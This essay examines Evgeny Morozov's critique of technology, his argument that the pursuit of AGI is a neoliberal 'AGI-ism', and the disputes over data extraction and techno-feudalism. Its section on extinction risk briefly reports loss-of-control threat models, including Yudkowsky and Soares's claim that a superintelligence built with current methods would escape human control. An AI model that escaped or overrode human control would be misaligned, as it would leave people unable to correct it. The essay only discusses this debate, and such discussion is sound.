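# Evgeny Morozov's critique of AGI ideology and the political economy of AI

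## Who Morozov is and what he means by solutionism

Evgeny Morozov (born 1984) is a writer and historian of science, best known as a critic of Silicon Valley. He grew up in Soligorsk, a potassium-mining town in Belarus, went to university in Bulgaria on a scholarship, and completed a doctorate in the history of science at Harvard in 2018. *Evgeny vs. the internet*, Michael Meyer's 2014 profile in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reports that by his late twenties Morozov had a monthly column in *Slate* that also ran in translation in leading newspapers in Germany, Spain, Italy and China. In 2019 he founded The Syllabus, a subscription service that uses machine learning to search thousands of journals, magazines, podcasts and video channels for material worth reading or watching.

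Morozov's recent work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), the goal of building AI systems generally smarter than humans. He argues that the pursuit of AGI rests on a market ideology, which he calls AGI-ism, and that this ideology continues an older habit of mind he named "solutionism" in 2013.

Morozov started out as an enthusiast. In 2006 he became director of new media at Transitions, a Prague-based organisation that promoted new media among independent journalists in the former Soviet bloc, and he travelled through Eastern Europe training bloggers. By 2008 he was frustrated because many of the projects had disappointed him. Where they did work, he told Meyer, governments had responded with new kinds of surveillance and hired bloggers of their own.

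In his first book, *The Net Delusion* (2011), he generalized from this experience, arguing that the internet also serves authoritarian states, which use it to conduct surveillance, spread propaganda and pursue dissidents. He used the term "cyber-utopianism" for the failure to see this. His main political target was the US government's "internet freedom" agenda, which sought to promote democracy abroad through the web. He thought this policy naive and even counterproductive. Clay Shirky, a New York University professor whom Morozov blamed for much of the confusion, had already accepted some of his criticisms in *The net advantage*, a reply to an earlier Morozov essay in the magazine *Prospect*.

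### What solutionism means

Morozov had already begun to doubt the question behind the book during a fellowship at Georgetown University that started in 2009. Asking whether the internet helps dictators or dissidents assumes that a single thing called "the internet" has a predictable effect on every country or industry it reaches. He called the habit of explaining everything through this supposed single force internet-centrism, and began putting "the internet" in scare quotes. Solutionism is the other main target of *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013).

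Morozov took the word "solutionism" from architecture and urban planning, where he says it refers to a preoccupation with "sexy, monumental, and narrow-minded solutions" to complex and contested problems. He uses it for an ideology that recasts political and moral dilemmas as technical problems that the right device or algorithm can solve efficiently. One mistake is to apply a quick fix to a real problem that does not suit one. A review quoted on MetaFilter gives the example of obesity, where solutionists offer apps that nudge people towards better meals instead of regulating what goes into food. The other mistake is to see a problem where there is none. Inefficiency, ambiguity and opacity are sometimes useful (a compromise between political parties may need some vagueness to survive), and Morozov writes that vices are "often virtues in disguise", a phrase highlighted in a review in La Vie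 des idées (2014).

Morozov can criticize solutionism without opposing technology or denying that technical fixes sometimes work. In the book, he complains about "the same tiring message that social fixes are always better" and asks for a better way of telling good technological fixes from bad ones.

His example of smart parking meters in Santa Monica, California, illustrates the distinction. Suppose a driver pays for an hour and leaves after twenty minutes. With an old meter, the next driver gets forty free minutes. The new meter has a sensor that detects the departure and resets the clock to zero, so the city can sell those forty minutes again. It also stops drivers from feeding the meter past the time limit. If the problem is running the parking system efficiently, the sensor solves it. But once the meter resets itself, drivers no longer face the question of who should have the leftover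 minutes, a stranger or the local government that bears the cost of the service. Morozov would use the same sensor but let the departing driver decide whether to reset the meter. He might also show statistics on whether the cars parked nearby are expensive new ones or old wrecks, so that drivers would have to think about parking as a public matter.

Christine Rosen, in her New Atlantis review of the book, *The Imperfectionist*, doubted that this would work. She asked why a choice at a parking meter would make anyone think harder about Facebook or public policy, and why designers should be responsible for making citizens more reflective when families and local communities might do it better. She also found it hard to see how such a meter would differ from the nudges and game-like rewards that Morozov attacks elsewhere. I think her objection succeeds against his remedy but not against his diagnosis.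 Whether or not a cleverer meter would make anyone a better citizen, the reset does settle a small question of distribution while settling a technical one.

### Algorithmic regulation and the quarrel with Tim O'Reilly

Morozov's term for solutionism in government, "algorithmic regulation", comes from one of its advocates. Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of computer books who helped to popularise the terms "open source" and "Web 2.0", set out the idea in *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, a chapter in the 2013 collection *Beyond Transparency*. His models were the autopilot, the spam filter and the central bank. In each case someone knows what outcome they want, measures in real time whether they are getting it, adjusts the rules as data come in, and periodically checks that the rules still work. O'Reilly wanted laws to state goals, and regulators to rewrite detailed rules when results disappoint,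 as programmers rewrite code. One of his examples was taxi licensing, which is supposed to guarantee good service but, he thought, did so poorly. Uber instead regulates drivers by reputation, asking passengers to rate each one and dropping those who do badly.

Morozov attacked this way of governing in a 2014 essay, *The Rise of Data and the Death of Politics*. He objected that feedback lets governments manage effects without addressing causes, and that it relies on goals being settled when citizens ought to be debating them. The dieting app is a small example of both problems. John Danaher, who discusses Morozov's worry for the IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technologies, thinks the underlying issue is legitimacy: whether good outcomes are enough to justify a government's power, or whether its procedures matter in their own right.

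O'Reilly has a reasonable defence. He told Daniel Araya, in *Tim O'Reilly talks algorithmic regulation, cyber-terrorism*, that he regretted the term because it made an easy target, and that the idea "takes nothing away from human governance". In his 2013 chapter, he warned that officials might use data for purposes other than the original one, and rejected the view that government should stand back and leave matters to the market. In a 2017 book, he added that the two sides of a regulatory dispute should debate the objectives before discussing how to reach and measure them.

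The two still disagree about whether data can resolve conflicts of interest, though. In the same book O'Reilly recalls his shock when Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told him that an anti-piracy bill had to balance the interests of Silicon Valley against those of Hollywood. He thought representatives should gather data and make an informed decision for the public. Morozov thinks conflicts of interest are a normal part of politics that no amount of data can remove. The taxi case favours him, because passenger ratings measure the ride, and a city that relies on them doesn't learn what drivers earn. Morozov's complaint about Uber, as Meyer describes it in CJR, was that a purely digital discussion leaves out regulation, infrastructure and the rights of cab drivers. By 2017 O'Reilly had moved somewhat towards this view. He noted that cities had limited taxi numbers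 partly because fare wars left drivers unable to make a decent living, said it was unclear whether Uber and Lyft were taking everyone's interests into account, and urged them to share their data.

The personal side of the quarrel was less productive. In a January 2013 Twitter exchange, which Global Nerdy reproduces, O'Reilly called himself "a convenient straw man" for Morozov, who he said attacked him but was never willing to talk. Morozov replied that he did not talk to "PR people". That spring he published "The Meme Hustler", a 16,000-word essay on O'Reilly in *The Baffler*. It centres on the shift from "free software" to "open source". Richard Stallman's free software movement had treated the right to study and alter programs as a matter of users' freedom, whereas "open source" recommended much the same practice on grounds of efficiency. Morozov thought that O'Reilly had removed the politics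 from the idea and then applied the emptied word "open" to government. *Business models and open source*, a comment by szoth (2019) on the Linux news site LWN, quotes a passage from the essay in which Morozov takes O'Reilly's advice to promote openness by its competitive advantages and replaces "openness" with "human rights". He implies that nobody would defend human rights that way.

In the interview with Araya, O'Reilly says that Stallman's story left out a great deal of software that programmers had given away under even freer licences, including software on which the internet ran, and that he, O'Reilly, broadened the story to include it. John Sundman, a novelist and former technical writer who has known O'Reilly since 1984, supports him in Wetmachine's *The "Meme Hustler" hustler*. Sundman recalls that the Unix operating system came with a licence that let students read and modify its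 code long before the 1998 fight over words. He adds that O'Reilly edited and published a book on the folly of technological solutions some two decades before Morozov wrote his. On the other side, Bradley Kuhn, a free software advocate who had dealt with O'Reilly and others like him, urged people to read Morozov's whole essay in *The Punditocracy of Unelected Technocrats* (2013). I think Morozov is right that the choice of words had political consequences, but I agree with Sundman that one publisher cannot have caused most of them.

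### What reviewers objected to

Other targets had similar complaints. Jeff Jarvis, a journalist who champions online openness, described Morozov's 2011 review of his book *Public Parts* as "more character assassination than discussion of ideas" in openDemocracy's *Intellectuals against the public sphere*. But Tom Slee, in *Morozov on Jarvis* (2011), thought some of the review's arguments were damning. Morozov also accuses American writers, including the essayist Steven Johnson, of spreading internet-centrism, and the reviewer in La Vie des idées calls his attacks on all of them ferocious.

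Reviewers objected to Morozov's tone. Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor whose own work Morozov had criticised, suspected him of wanting to be "a Bill O'Reilly for intellectuals", after the combative American television host. Morozov told Meyer that his job was to deter people from producing nonsense, by ridicule if need be. Other criticisms concerned the substance of his work. Rosen, who enjoyed the invective, objected that his labels lump unlike people together. He treats Nicholas Carr, a fellow sceptic who had written about what the web does to attention, much as he treats the enthusiasts. She also found him better at diagnosis than remedy. When he writes that "we" must tell companies what we want, she asks who "we" are, and whether companies will respond to rewards or penalties. Alison Powell, in an LSE *Book review* (2013), liked the thoughtful examples in the final chapter but found that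 the critique hardly gets beyond the point that not everything is about the internet. Joshua Cohen, the Stanford professor who had published some of Morozov's first long essays, told Meyer that Morozov had yet to write anything that would survive the scrutiny he gives to others.

I think Alexis Madrigal, then a writer at *The Atlantic*, made the most damaging criticism of Morozov, which Nieman Reports' *Tech Criticism and Its Discontents* discusses. Morozov infers an ideology from what technologists write but rarely finds out what people do with the products. "Examining ideology is important," Madrigal wrote. "But so is understanding practice." For example, someone who counts her steps may have no theory of the quantified self.

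### From technology criticism to political economy

Two years later Morozov said much the same about himself. *The Taming of Tech Criticism* (2015), another essay for *The Baffler*, begins as a review of Carr's *The Glass Cage*, a book about the skills people lose when machines take over their tasks. Morozov objects that Carr compares self-driving cars only with ordinary cars, not with good public transport, and so reduces a question about how a society should organise and pay for travel to one about the driver's state of mind. He then turns to his own record. Michael Sacasas, in *Tech Criticism! What is it Good For?* (The Frailest Thing, 2015), calls this part of the essay "uncharacteristically confessional".

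Morozov once interpreted a smart rubbish bin that uploads pictures of its contents to Facebook as an experiment in getting friends to police one another's behaviour. He now admits that a skilled critic can explain any gadget this way, simply by assuming that somebody holds confused ideas about technology. The bin's inventors may only have found a European Commission subsidy, and people who rely on apps may be short of time, whatever they believe about convenience. He writes that critics treat users and manufacturers as "theoretical constructs" instead of studying them, which concedes almost all of Madrigal's point.

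He also gives up the hope that better ideas will produce better products. Carr wanted designers to leave users a little more to do, and Morozov asks why a profit-seeking company would agree. He adds that a critic can say how to design a more humane smart energy meter, but not whether such meters are the right answer to climate change. His own reflective parking meter of 2013 fails by the same standard. He concludes that technology criticism without a radical political project "simply doesn't have the goods".

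Morozov's new position centres on "neoliberalism", the doctrine that markets, competition and private firms should organise as much of social life as possible. People usually associate it with the privatisation and deregulation of the Thatcher and Reagan years, and its critics use the name far more than its supporters do. Morozov is most interested in what happens to problems that citizens once took to political institutions. Trade unions and left-wing parties won workers free time through legal limits on hours and the free weekend. Now, he says, people look to Google to save them a few minutes a day. A critic who responds by asking consumers to choose their gadgets more wisely has accepted that the market should settle the matter, which is why Morozov calls technology criticism "the theoretical vanguard of the neoliberal project".

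Carr replied in Rough Type's *Evgeny Morozov has a litmus test for technology critics* that Morozov wanted to disqualify every approach except his own. The objection has some merit, because Carr's chapter on airline pilots, whose responses in an emergency may suffer after years of near-complete automation, describes a problem that a publicly owned airline would have too. Alan Jacobs, writing in The New Atlantis, suspected that the new position would simply let Morozov go on telling everyone else that they were wrong. Morozov's essay does little to dispel that suspicion, since it offers no programme. He admits that he has no convincing answer to why anyone should practise technology criticism at all, and says that radicals would do better to work on other struggles and jot down thoughts about technology along the way.

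He did not quite follow that advice. He kept writing about technology, but increasingly about who owns data and infrastructure, and he looked for cases where people had built computer systems for purposes other than profit. *The Santiago Boys*, his nine-part podcast from 2023, follows one such group, the engineers in Salvador Allende's Chile who worked on Cybersyn, a project to manage the nationalised part of the economy in the early 1970s, according to Vázquez's introduction to a *Jacobin* interview with Morozov.

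## The argument that AGI is a market ideology

Morozov applied this political economy to AI in *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, which the *New York Times* published on 30 June 2023. A month earlier, more than 350 technology executives, researchers and academics had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before that, Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and others had asked for a six-month pause in developing advanced systems. Morozov answered that the real risks of AGI are political, and that making the machines safe would not remove them.

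Morozov says the people building AGI believe that it is inevitable and that a safe version would benefit everyone. He calls these beliefs "AGI-ism". Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in 2022 that AGI was "probably necessary for humanity to survive". To someone who thinks this, not building it seems immoral. Morozov thinks such people have unknowingly absorbed Margaret Thatcher's claim that there is no alternative to the market, and he doesn't accuse them of lying.

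Morozov starts from the fact that private companies are building AGI and will have to earn back their investors' money. He expects them to sell it to hospitals, schools and governments as the answer to their problems, much as solutionists sold apps. Even if AGI works and doesn't turn on its makers, he argues, selling it this way will reinforce three biases of neoliberalism: that private actors outperform public ones (the market bias), that adjusting to conditions is better than changing them (the adaptation bias), and that efficiency matters more than social purposes (the efficiency bias).

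### The market bias and the forecast about prices

Morozov illustrates the market bias with Uber, which once courted cities as a substitute for public transport. Investors absorbed multibillion-dollar losses to keep fares low, expecting self-driving cars to cut labour costs. When the cars did not arrive and the investors wanted returns, Uber raised its prices. People who had come to rely on it instead of buses and trains were stuck. Morozov expected AGI companies to follow the same course, with a "charm offensive" of heavily subsidised services and then an "ugly retrenchment", in which dependent users and public agencies pay to make the services profitable.

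Morozov had reason to think the companies would need the money. He cited an estimate that ChatGPT cost $700,000 a day to run, and a report that OpenAI had considered raising another $100 billion. Later evidence also supports his argument. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, notes in its 2025 account of AGI mythology that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. A contract needs some measurable threshold, but this one has little to do with the "abundance" Altman promised.

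The subsidised services did come. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT to federal agencies for a year at $1 per agency, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, soon made a similar offer. Steep price rises are harder to find. OpenAI charged developers $30 per million input tokens (fragments of words) for GPT-4 in March 2023, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025. Between those dates it added a $200-a-month subscription for heavy users to its $20 one, so a customer's bill can grow even as the price per token falls.

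The comparison with Uber does not hold for costs. An hour of a driver's work does not get much cheaper from year to year, so Uber could end its subsidy only by raising prices. The cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen quickly, so an AI company can end a subsidy by keeping its price the same as its costs fall. An agency can also switch between several suppliers more easily than a town can rebuild a bus network.

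Dependence has sometimes favoured the customer over the supplier. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts how, on 27 February 2026, President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a threat to the supply chain and banned it from government contracts, along with any business that used it. A town council or a hospital, the kind of body Morozov was worried about, has no such leverage. The cheap offers to public bodies that he forecast are documented, but the price shock is not.

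In *New York Times Demands Caricatures in Talking About AI*, Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, argues that Morozov frames the market bias badly by treating government and market as alternatives, when governments write the rules of every market. The US government paid Moderna nearly $1 billion to develop a Covid vaccine and let it keep control of the result. It could have hired the same company on condition that all the technology be open. That would have been just as capitalist and, Baker thinks, would have produced fewer billionaires. He suggests funding AI research on the same condition and making developers liable for the harm their systems cause.

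This is a good objection because Morozov's warning about Uber concerns a service whose owner is free to set any price, and a contract can prevent that. But Baker's open contracts require a government that wants them, and a government that shares the market bias won't ask for them.

### Adaptation and efficiency

Morozov illustrates the adaptation bias with a 2017 scheme in Chicago that offered subway riders rewards for avoiding peak times. Its creators tried to change riders' behavior because they thought it too hard to change the supply, for instance by raising funds for public transport. Similarly, he says, an app can nudge people to keep up their walks without anyone asking why their town has no public spaces to walk in. He sees the same bias in Altman's remark that he was nervous about how fast institutions could adapt to AI. Morozov asks why institutions should only adapt when they could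 have their own plans for improving human intelligence.

The Chicago example is weaker than it looks. The web page Morozov links to describes a rebate that helped commuters avoid the baseball crowds at Wrigley Field. A small reward seems a sensible way to spread out a game-day crowd, and it would still have been useful if the subway had received more funding. His general claim still holds, since a cheap adjustment can reduce the pressure on a government to do something expensive, but he needed an example where that happened.

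Morozov connects the efficiency bias most closely with how AI works. Universities teach Renaissance history to a handful of students, and a newspaper may print an article on corruption abroad that gets only a dozen page views, because the rest of the institution subsidises such work. He argues that an AGI brought in to "fix" the institution would act like a ruthless consultant and overlook their value, because such missions rarely appear as numbers even in annual reports, the sort of material used to train the models. He adds that it could not infer the meaning of the Hippocratic oath by observing hospitals that have become profit centres.

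The argument's premise about training data is wrong. Language models learn from books, essays and journalism as well as annual reports, and that material includes many defences of small humanities courses, so a chatbot can explain what a Renaissance history class is for. The damage occurs when a manager asks it to cut the cost per student, and a human consultant with the same instructions would do the same damage. The argument would be stronger if it focused on who sets the goal, which is also closer to Morozov's politics.

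Baker denies that the economy pursues efficiency at all. Americans trade about $40 trillion in shares a year, and he doubts that halving this would make investment any worse. They also fill in their own tax returns, a job European governments do for their citizens. He says the economy is arranged to move income to the top, and that it is "positively bizarre" for a critic to accept the winners' claim that it is arranged for efficiency. Morozov could reply that by efficiency he means the standard managers use to justify their decisions, whatever the results. But his own examples favour Baker, because hospitals that put elective surgery ahead of emergency care and newspapers that value articles by page views are following revenue.

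Writing on Econlib, a free-market website, Walter Donway defends neoliberalism against Morozov's critique. He says private enterprise has done far more than help people adapt, supplying food, medicines, housing and transport on an unprecedented scale. He argues that a few disappointing start-ups from the past two decades are no basis for judging capitalism, and that companies in a free market cannot force their products on public institutions. He also sees no particular evidence that AI developers are more neoliberal than other businesspeople.

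Morozov infers a creed from a few public statements, the same fault that Alexis Madrigal had found in his earlier work. Calling the creed neoliberal raises a further problem. Friedrich Hayek defended markets on the ground that no planner could process as much information as they do, but a machine cleverer than everyone might be able to. *The Race That Never Ends*, a sceptical response to the historian Quinn Slobodian in The Ideas Letter, reports his argument that an engineer's picture of society as a factory has displaced Hayek's picture of it as a garden. If Slobodian is right, the builders of AGI have abandoned neoliberal theory even while they profit from neoliberal policy. Morozov's more cautious claim, that "the rush to build" AGI will help neoliberalism, depends only on their profiting from the policy.

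### What the machines can do, and what intelligence is

Three months earlier, Morozov had taken a lower view of the technology itself. In *The problem with artificial intelligence* (2023), an essay for *The Guardian*, he proposed retiring the term "artificial intelligence" because today's systems are "neither artificial nor intelligent". He argued that they aren't artificial because they draw their strength from the work of artists, musicians, programmers and writers, and aren't intelligent because they only match patterns. The cold-war military funded the development of this ability, and one early use of neural networks was to spot ships in aerial photographs.

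Morozov also argued that intelligence needs generalisation, which needs emotion. He borrowed the idea of "bi-logic" from the Chilean psychoanalyst Ignacio Matte Blanco, who held that human thought combines a static formal logic, which looks for differences, with an emotional logic that erases them. In Morozov's example, Marcel Duchamp knew that a urinal belonged in a bathroom, but emotional logic let him disregard that and turn one into a work of art in 1917. On this view, machines have only the formal logic, because they have no sense of history, injury or nostalgia. When Morozov asked ChatGPT which of today's objects Duchamp would choose, it suggested smartphones, electric scooters and face masks, which he thought predictable.

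In the *New York Times* essay, Morozov argued more generally that older AI relied on explicit rules, and so needed someone like Newton to ask why apples fall. The new systems observe millions of falling apples and predict the next one. He called this a refusal, "by design", to grasp reality beyond the surface of the data.

That claim has not lasted. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours (Live Science, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. No amount of watching water could have shown this. The agents reasoned from a theory to a consequence that no one had observed, which is much closer to Newton's work than to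 counting apples.

Bi-logic holds up somewhat better, since Morozov had already accepted that machines can do formal reasoning, which includes proofs. But finding a new proof takes a lot of generalising, which he had said requires emotion. He has since written more favourably about using generative AI himself.

This does little to weaken the case against AGI-ism, which supposes that AGI will work. That gives it an advantage over arguments that depend entirely on the technology being useless. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman used to agree with critics who made such arguments, but in *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026) he describes their poor predictions as a reason to stop listening to them.

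Morozov's more important claim about intelligence is that the AGI lobby unwittingly agrees with Thatcher that there is "no such thing as society", because it looks for intelligence inside individual heads. He writes that being clever comes more easily to someone with a Library of Congress fellowship than to someone who holds down several jobs in a town that has no bookstore. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) found that accounts of AGI differ on whether intelligence belongs to individuals, so he overstates how uniform the lobby's view is. But his point about fellowships and bookstores is true whatever the lobby believes, and he bases a policy on it. He objected that a proposal in *Politico* for a "Manhattan Project for A.I. Safety" assumes there is no alternative to AGI, and asked for a Manhattan Project for culture, education and the institutions that nurture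 them.

The objection doesn't quite work. A government might pay for safety research simply because companies are building the technology, wisely or not, and more libraries would not make their systems safer. It could also pay for both safety research and libraries. Morozov fears that in practice AGI will leave fewer libraries and scholarships. That is possible, but he infers it from his view of neoliberalism and gives no figures.

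### Whether AGI could kill everyone

Morozov leaves open whether AGI could cause human extinction. He writes that AGI "may or may not" prove an existential threat, depending on how (and if) the robot rebellion unfolds, but that AGI-ism already is one. He uses "existential" in two senses. In the first claim it has the meaning intended by the signatories of the May statement, that everyone might die. In the second it means serious harm to public institutions and civic life, which later generations could repair.

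Others go further than Morozov. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that the extinction thesis mainly distracts from surveillance and the concentration of computing power. Natasha Lennard makes a similar charge against technology executives in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026).

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) criticized this kind of argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the hype and investment around AI, and thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the moratorium letter. Their criticism mostly doesn't apply to Morozov, who says the distraction is the belief that AGI is inevitable.

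A harder argument for Morozov to answer comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is discussed in Lawfare. They expect disaster if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, because engineers train these systems instead of designing them part by part, and do not understand the result. This applies to a ministry, a university or a workers' cooperative as much as to a start-up, so if they are right, public ownership and good intentions would not help. Whether they are right depends on facts about the machines. The ideology of the people building them can help explain why they take the risk, but it is not evidence of how large the risk is.

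Morozov's argument therefore helps explain who gains from AGI, who loses, and what governments neglect while they wait for it, but it can't show how likely people are to lose control of AGI or give them a reason to fear that less. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) starts from much the same account of neoliberalism and reaches the more alarming conclusion that neoliberal policy is a "special breeding ground" for superintelligence, because it hands collective decisions to markets and to the automated systems of the firms within them.

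The label also leaves out many of the people who most fear AGI. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) separates the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, from the accelerationists who expect AI to bring abundance. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) calls AGI a "transcendent risk" and argues for blocking its development and building other things instead. These writers reject the idea that AGI is inevitable as firmly as Morozov does.

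### Inevitability and the calls to slow down

There is good evidence that AGI's builders did present it as inevitable. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from late 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Both writers treat AGI as the next stage of human progress, and neither presents his firm as a business with competitors. The sample is small, but the two men lead rival companies with different attitudes to risk.

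In 2026 both men began to describe the speed of development as a choice. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

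Amodei's plan fits AGI-ism fairly well. He opposes a general pause, and although he wants AGI to arrive more slowly and safely, he still expects it to arrive and do good. Altman and Brockman's statement fits less well, since offering to forgo something implies that it isn't inevitable. A government power to stop a company's training run is also hardly neoliberal. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

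Executives' proposals to slow AI can be good even if they are selfish. Critics can always object that the executives are protecting their own position, and Mladina's *Prazne obljube pogube* (2026), an article in a Slovenian weekly, says that these initiatives do not come from the altruism of technology moguls. But defending Morozov's thesis this way would be a mistake, because nothing could count against the thesis if both racing ahead and slowing down were taken as proof of it. His claim that the builders present AGI as inevitable is weaker than it was in 2023, but his claim that they can think of no better way to expand human intelligence has held up, since Amodei and Altman are arguing about how fast private laboratories should go, and neither proposes to spend the money on schools and libraries.

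### Who has taken up the idea

Many writers now make similar arguments, often independently. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes AGI as a promise set so far in the future that nobody can check it, which keeps venture capitalists investing. Neither this paper nor Barkett's lists Morozov in its bibliography. *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a reading note by Oscar Sánchez at Mexico's national university, discusses Morozov's essay directly.

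The AI Now Institute cites Morozov once, for his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*, when it calls the preference for AGI over other ways of solving hard problems "a supercharged form of technosolutionism". It doesn't mention AGI-ism. One of its examples is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate harm from data centres by arguing that people are not set up to coordinate on climate change and that AGI has a better chance of solving it. AI Now adds to Morozov's account by arguing that earlier solutionists had to show how their device would solve the problem, while people who promise AGI can leave that for the AGI to work out.

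## How he explains the power of technology companies, and what he would do about it

Morozov's warning about AGI assumes that a few companies can make schools, hospitals and governments depend on them. His explanation of how they do it predates the current AI boom. He uses the term "data extractivism" because he thinks technology companies treat data much as mining companies treat ore.

A company first offers a service free or below cost and records what people do with it. It then trains software on these records and sells the software to businesses and public bodies. These customers come to rely on it because they lack the data and the engineers to build their own. Google Maps fits this pattern fairly well. Google collects traffic speeds from phones running the free app, uses them to predict journey times, and charges other companies for access. Uber disclosed in its 2019 share prospectus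 that it had paid Google $58 million for maps over three years.

Morozov argued in *The Real Privacy Problem* (2013), an essay for MIT Technology Review, that privacy rights giving individuals control over their data would not stop this process, even though it starts with people handing over data. He drew on Spiros Simitis, a German data protection commissioner who warned in 1985 that institutions would use automated records to push people to behave like model patients, taxpayers or employees. Morozov calls the result "invisible barbed wire". People feel free to go anywhere and do not notice the limits, which they never chose.

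His best example is insurance. Suppose healthy people let an insurer track their exercise in return for a discount. Once enough of them have joined, the insurer assumes that anyone who refuses has something to hide, and charges them more. They still have a right to privacy, but using it now costs money. Paying people for their data, as the computer scientist Jaron Lanier proposed, would only give the healthy another reason to join.

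The example shows that individual consent is not enough, but a government can also forbid insurers to use the data. Since 2014, US law has barred health insurers from charging individual customers more because they are ill. Morozov's own suggestions in 2013 were weaker. He wanted people to consider refusing to track themselves, and he wanted apps that tell users how many others might lose their insurance because of shared data. Such an app has the same weakness as his reflective parking meter.

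### The dispute with Zuboff

Shoshana Zuboff, an emeritus professor at Harvard Business School, wrote the best-known account of how companies gather data, *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Her central concept is "behavioural surplus". Google first used search records to improve its search engine, then to predict which advertisements people would click. The second use gave it a reason to collect data everywhere and to steer behaviour as well as predict it. Zuboff sees this as a new economic order with its own imperatives. In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (2019), she argues that democracies can restrain or even outlaw it, because people created it.

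Morozov reviewed Zuboff's book at great length in *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019). He admired her documentation of what the companies do, but thought she blamed the surveillance and not the capitalism. He noted that her first book, a 1988 study of computers in the workplace, uses the word "capitalism" once in nearly five hundred pages, in a quotation from Max Weber. He wrote that anyone unwilling to discuss capitalism "had better keep quiet about surveillance capitalism" (quoted in Morgan's 2019 review of the book).

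He offered a simpler theory, which cristobalrn (2021) sets out in a Spanish summary of the essay. Technology companies, like other companies, want long-term profits. They pursue them by outgrowing competitors, pushing costs on to others and using political influence, and they collect data where that helps. Uber's backers accepted its losses because they wanted it to beat its rivals, and data played little part in that decision. Morozov also objects that Zuboff's theory focuses on how companies treat their users, which makes Amazon's treatment of its warehouse workers look like a lesser problem than its treatment of Alexa owners.

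Morozov pointed out that his theory could accommodate a shift from personalised advertising to cloud computing or AI, and the largest companies have since moved a long way in that direction, although advertising still pays for much of what Google and Meta spend on AI. But the search for profit explains almost anything a company does, so it doesn't help a legislator understand why Google wants to know where people are and a steelmaker doesn't. Zuboff's account explains that difference. If manipulation is the harm, banning the advertising that rewards it could help people without ending capitalism, and Morozov gives little reason to think otherwise.

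### Whether the platforms are feudal

Other critics thought capitalism might be giving way to something worse. Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, argues in New Left Review's *Quantity to Quality* that "cloud capital" has replaced productive capital as the dominant factor in the economy. On his account, a merchant who sells through Amazon is not really in a market, because Amazon's algorithm determines which customers see which goods and Amazon takes a cut of the sale, as a feudal lord took part of the harvest.

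The French economist Cédric Durand made a more detailed case in *Technoféodalisme* (2020). Data are most valuable inside the platform that collects them, so users cannot easily take them elsewhere. Competition weakens, and the platform's owner can take a share of other businesses' earnings without producing much itself.

Morozov used feudal language himself around 2016, as he admits in a footnote to *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022). He gave it up because of how Marxists define feudalism. In their account, feudal lords took part of the peasants' produce by law and the threat of violence, and had little reason to improve production. Capitalists employ people who need wages, and competition forces them to invest. Morozov says the platforms plainly invest, which landlords living on rents would not need to do. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its spending on research and development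 from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020. Amazon spent $42.7 billion in 2020 and employed over a million people.

He also argues that Google makes a product, search results, and compares the company with Spotify. Spotify lost $810 million in 2020, after years of paying music labels heavily. Google pays nothing to index other people's web pages, and Morozov thinks this explains its profits better than its users' data does. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Microsoft's Bing indexes the same web on similar terms and earns far less. The US antitrust case over Google's search business supports Durand more than Morozov. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in 2021 alone the company had paid $26.3 billion, largely to be the default search engine on phones and browsers.

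Morozov's other argument is historical. The historian Robert Brenner thought that wage labour and competition drove capitalism, and treated plunder as external to it. Immanuel Wallerstein thought that rich regions had always grown partly by taking wealth from poor ones. Morozov sides with Wallerstein, and cites Marx's remark that wage labour in Europe needed slavery in the Americas as its "pedestal". If capitalists have always taken what they could get cheaply, a company that takes data without asking is behaving as capitalists normally do. The argument is convincing as history, but it makes "capitalism" so broad that it is hard to say what evidence would show that capitalism had ended.

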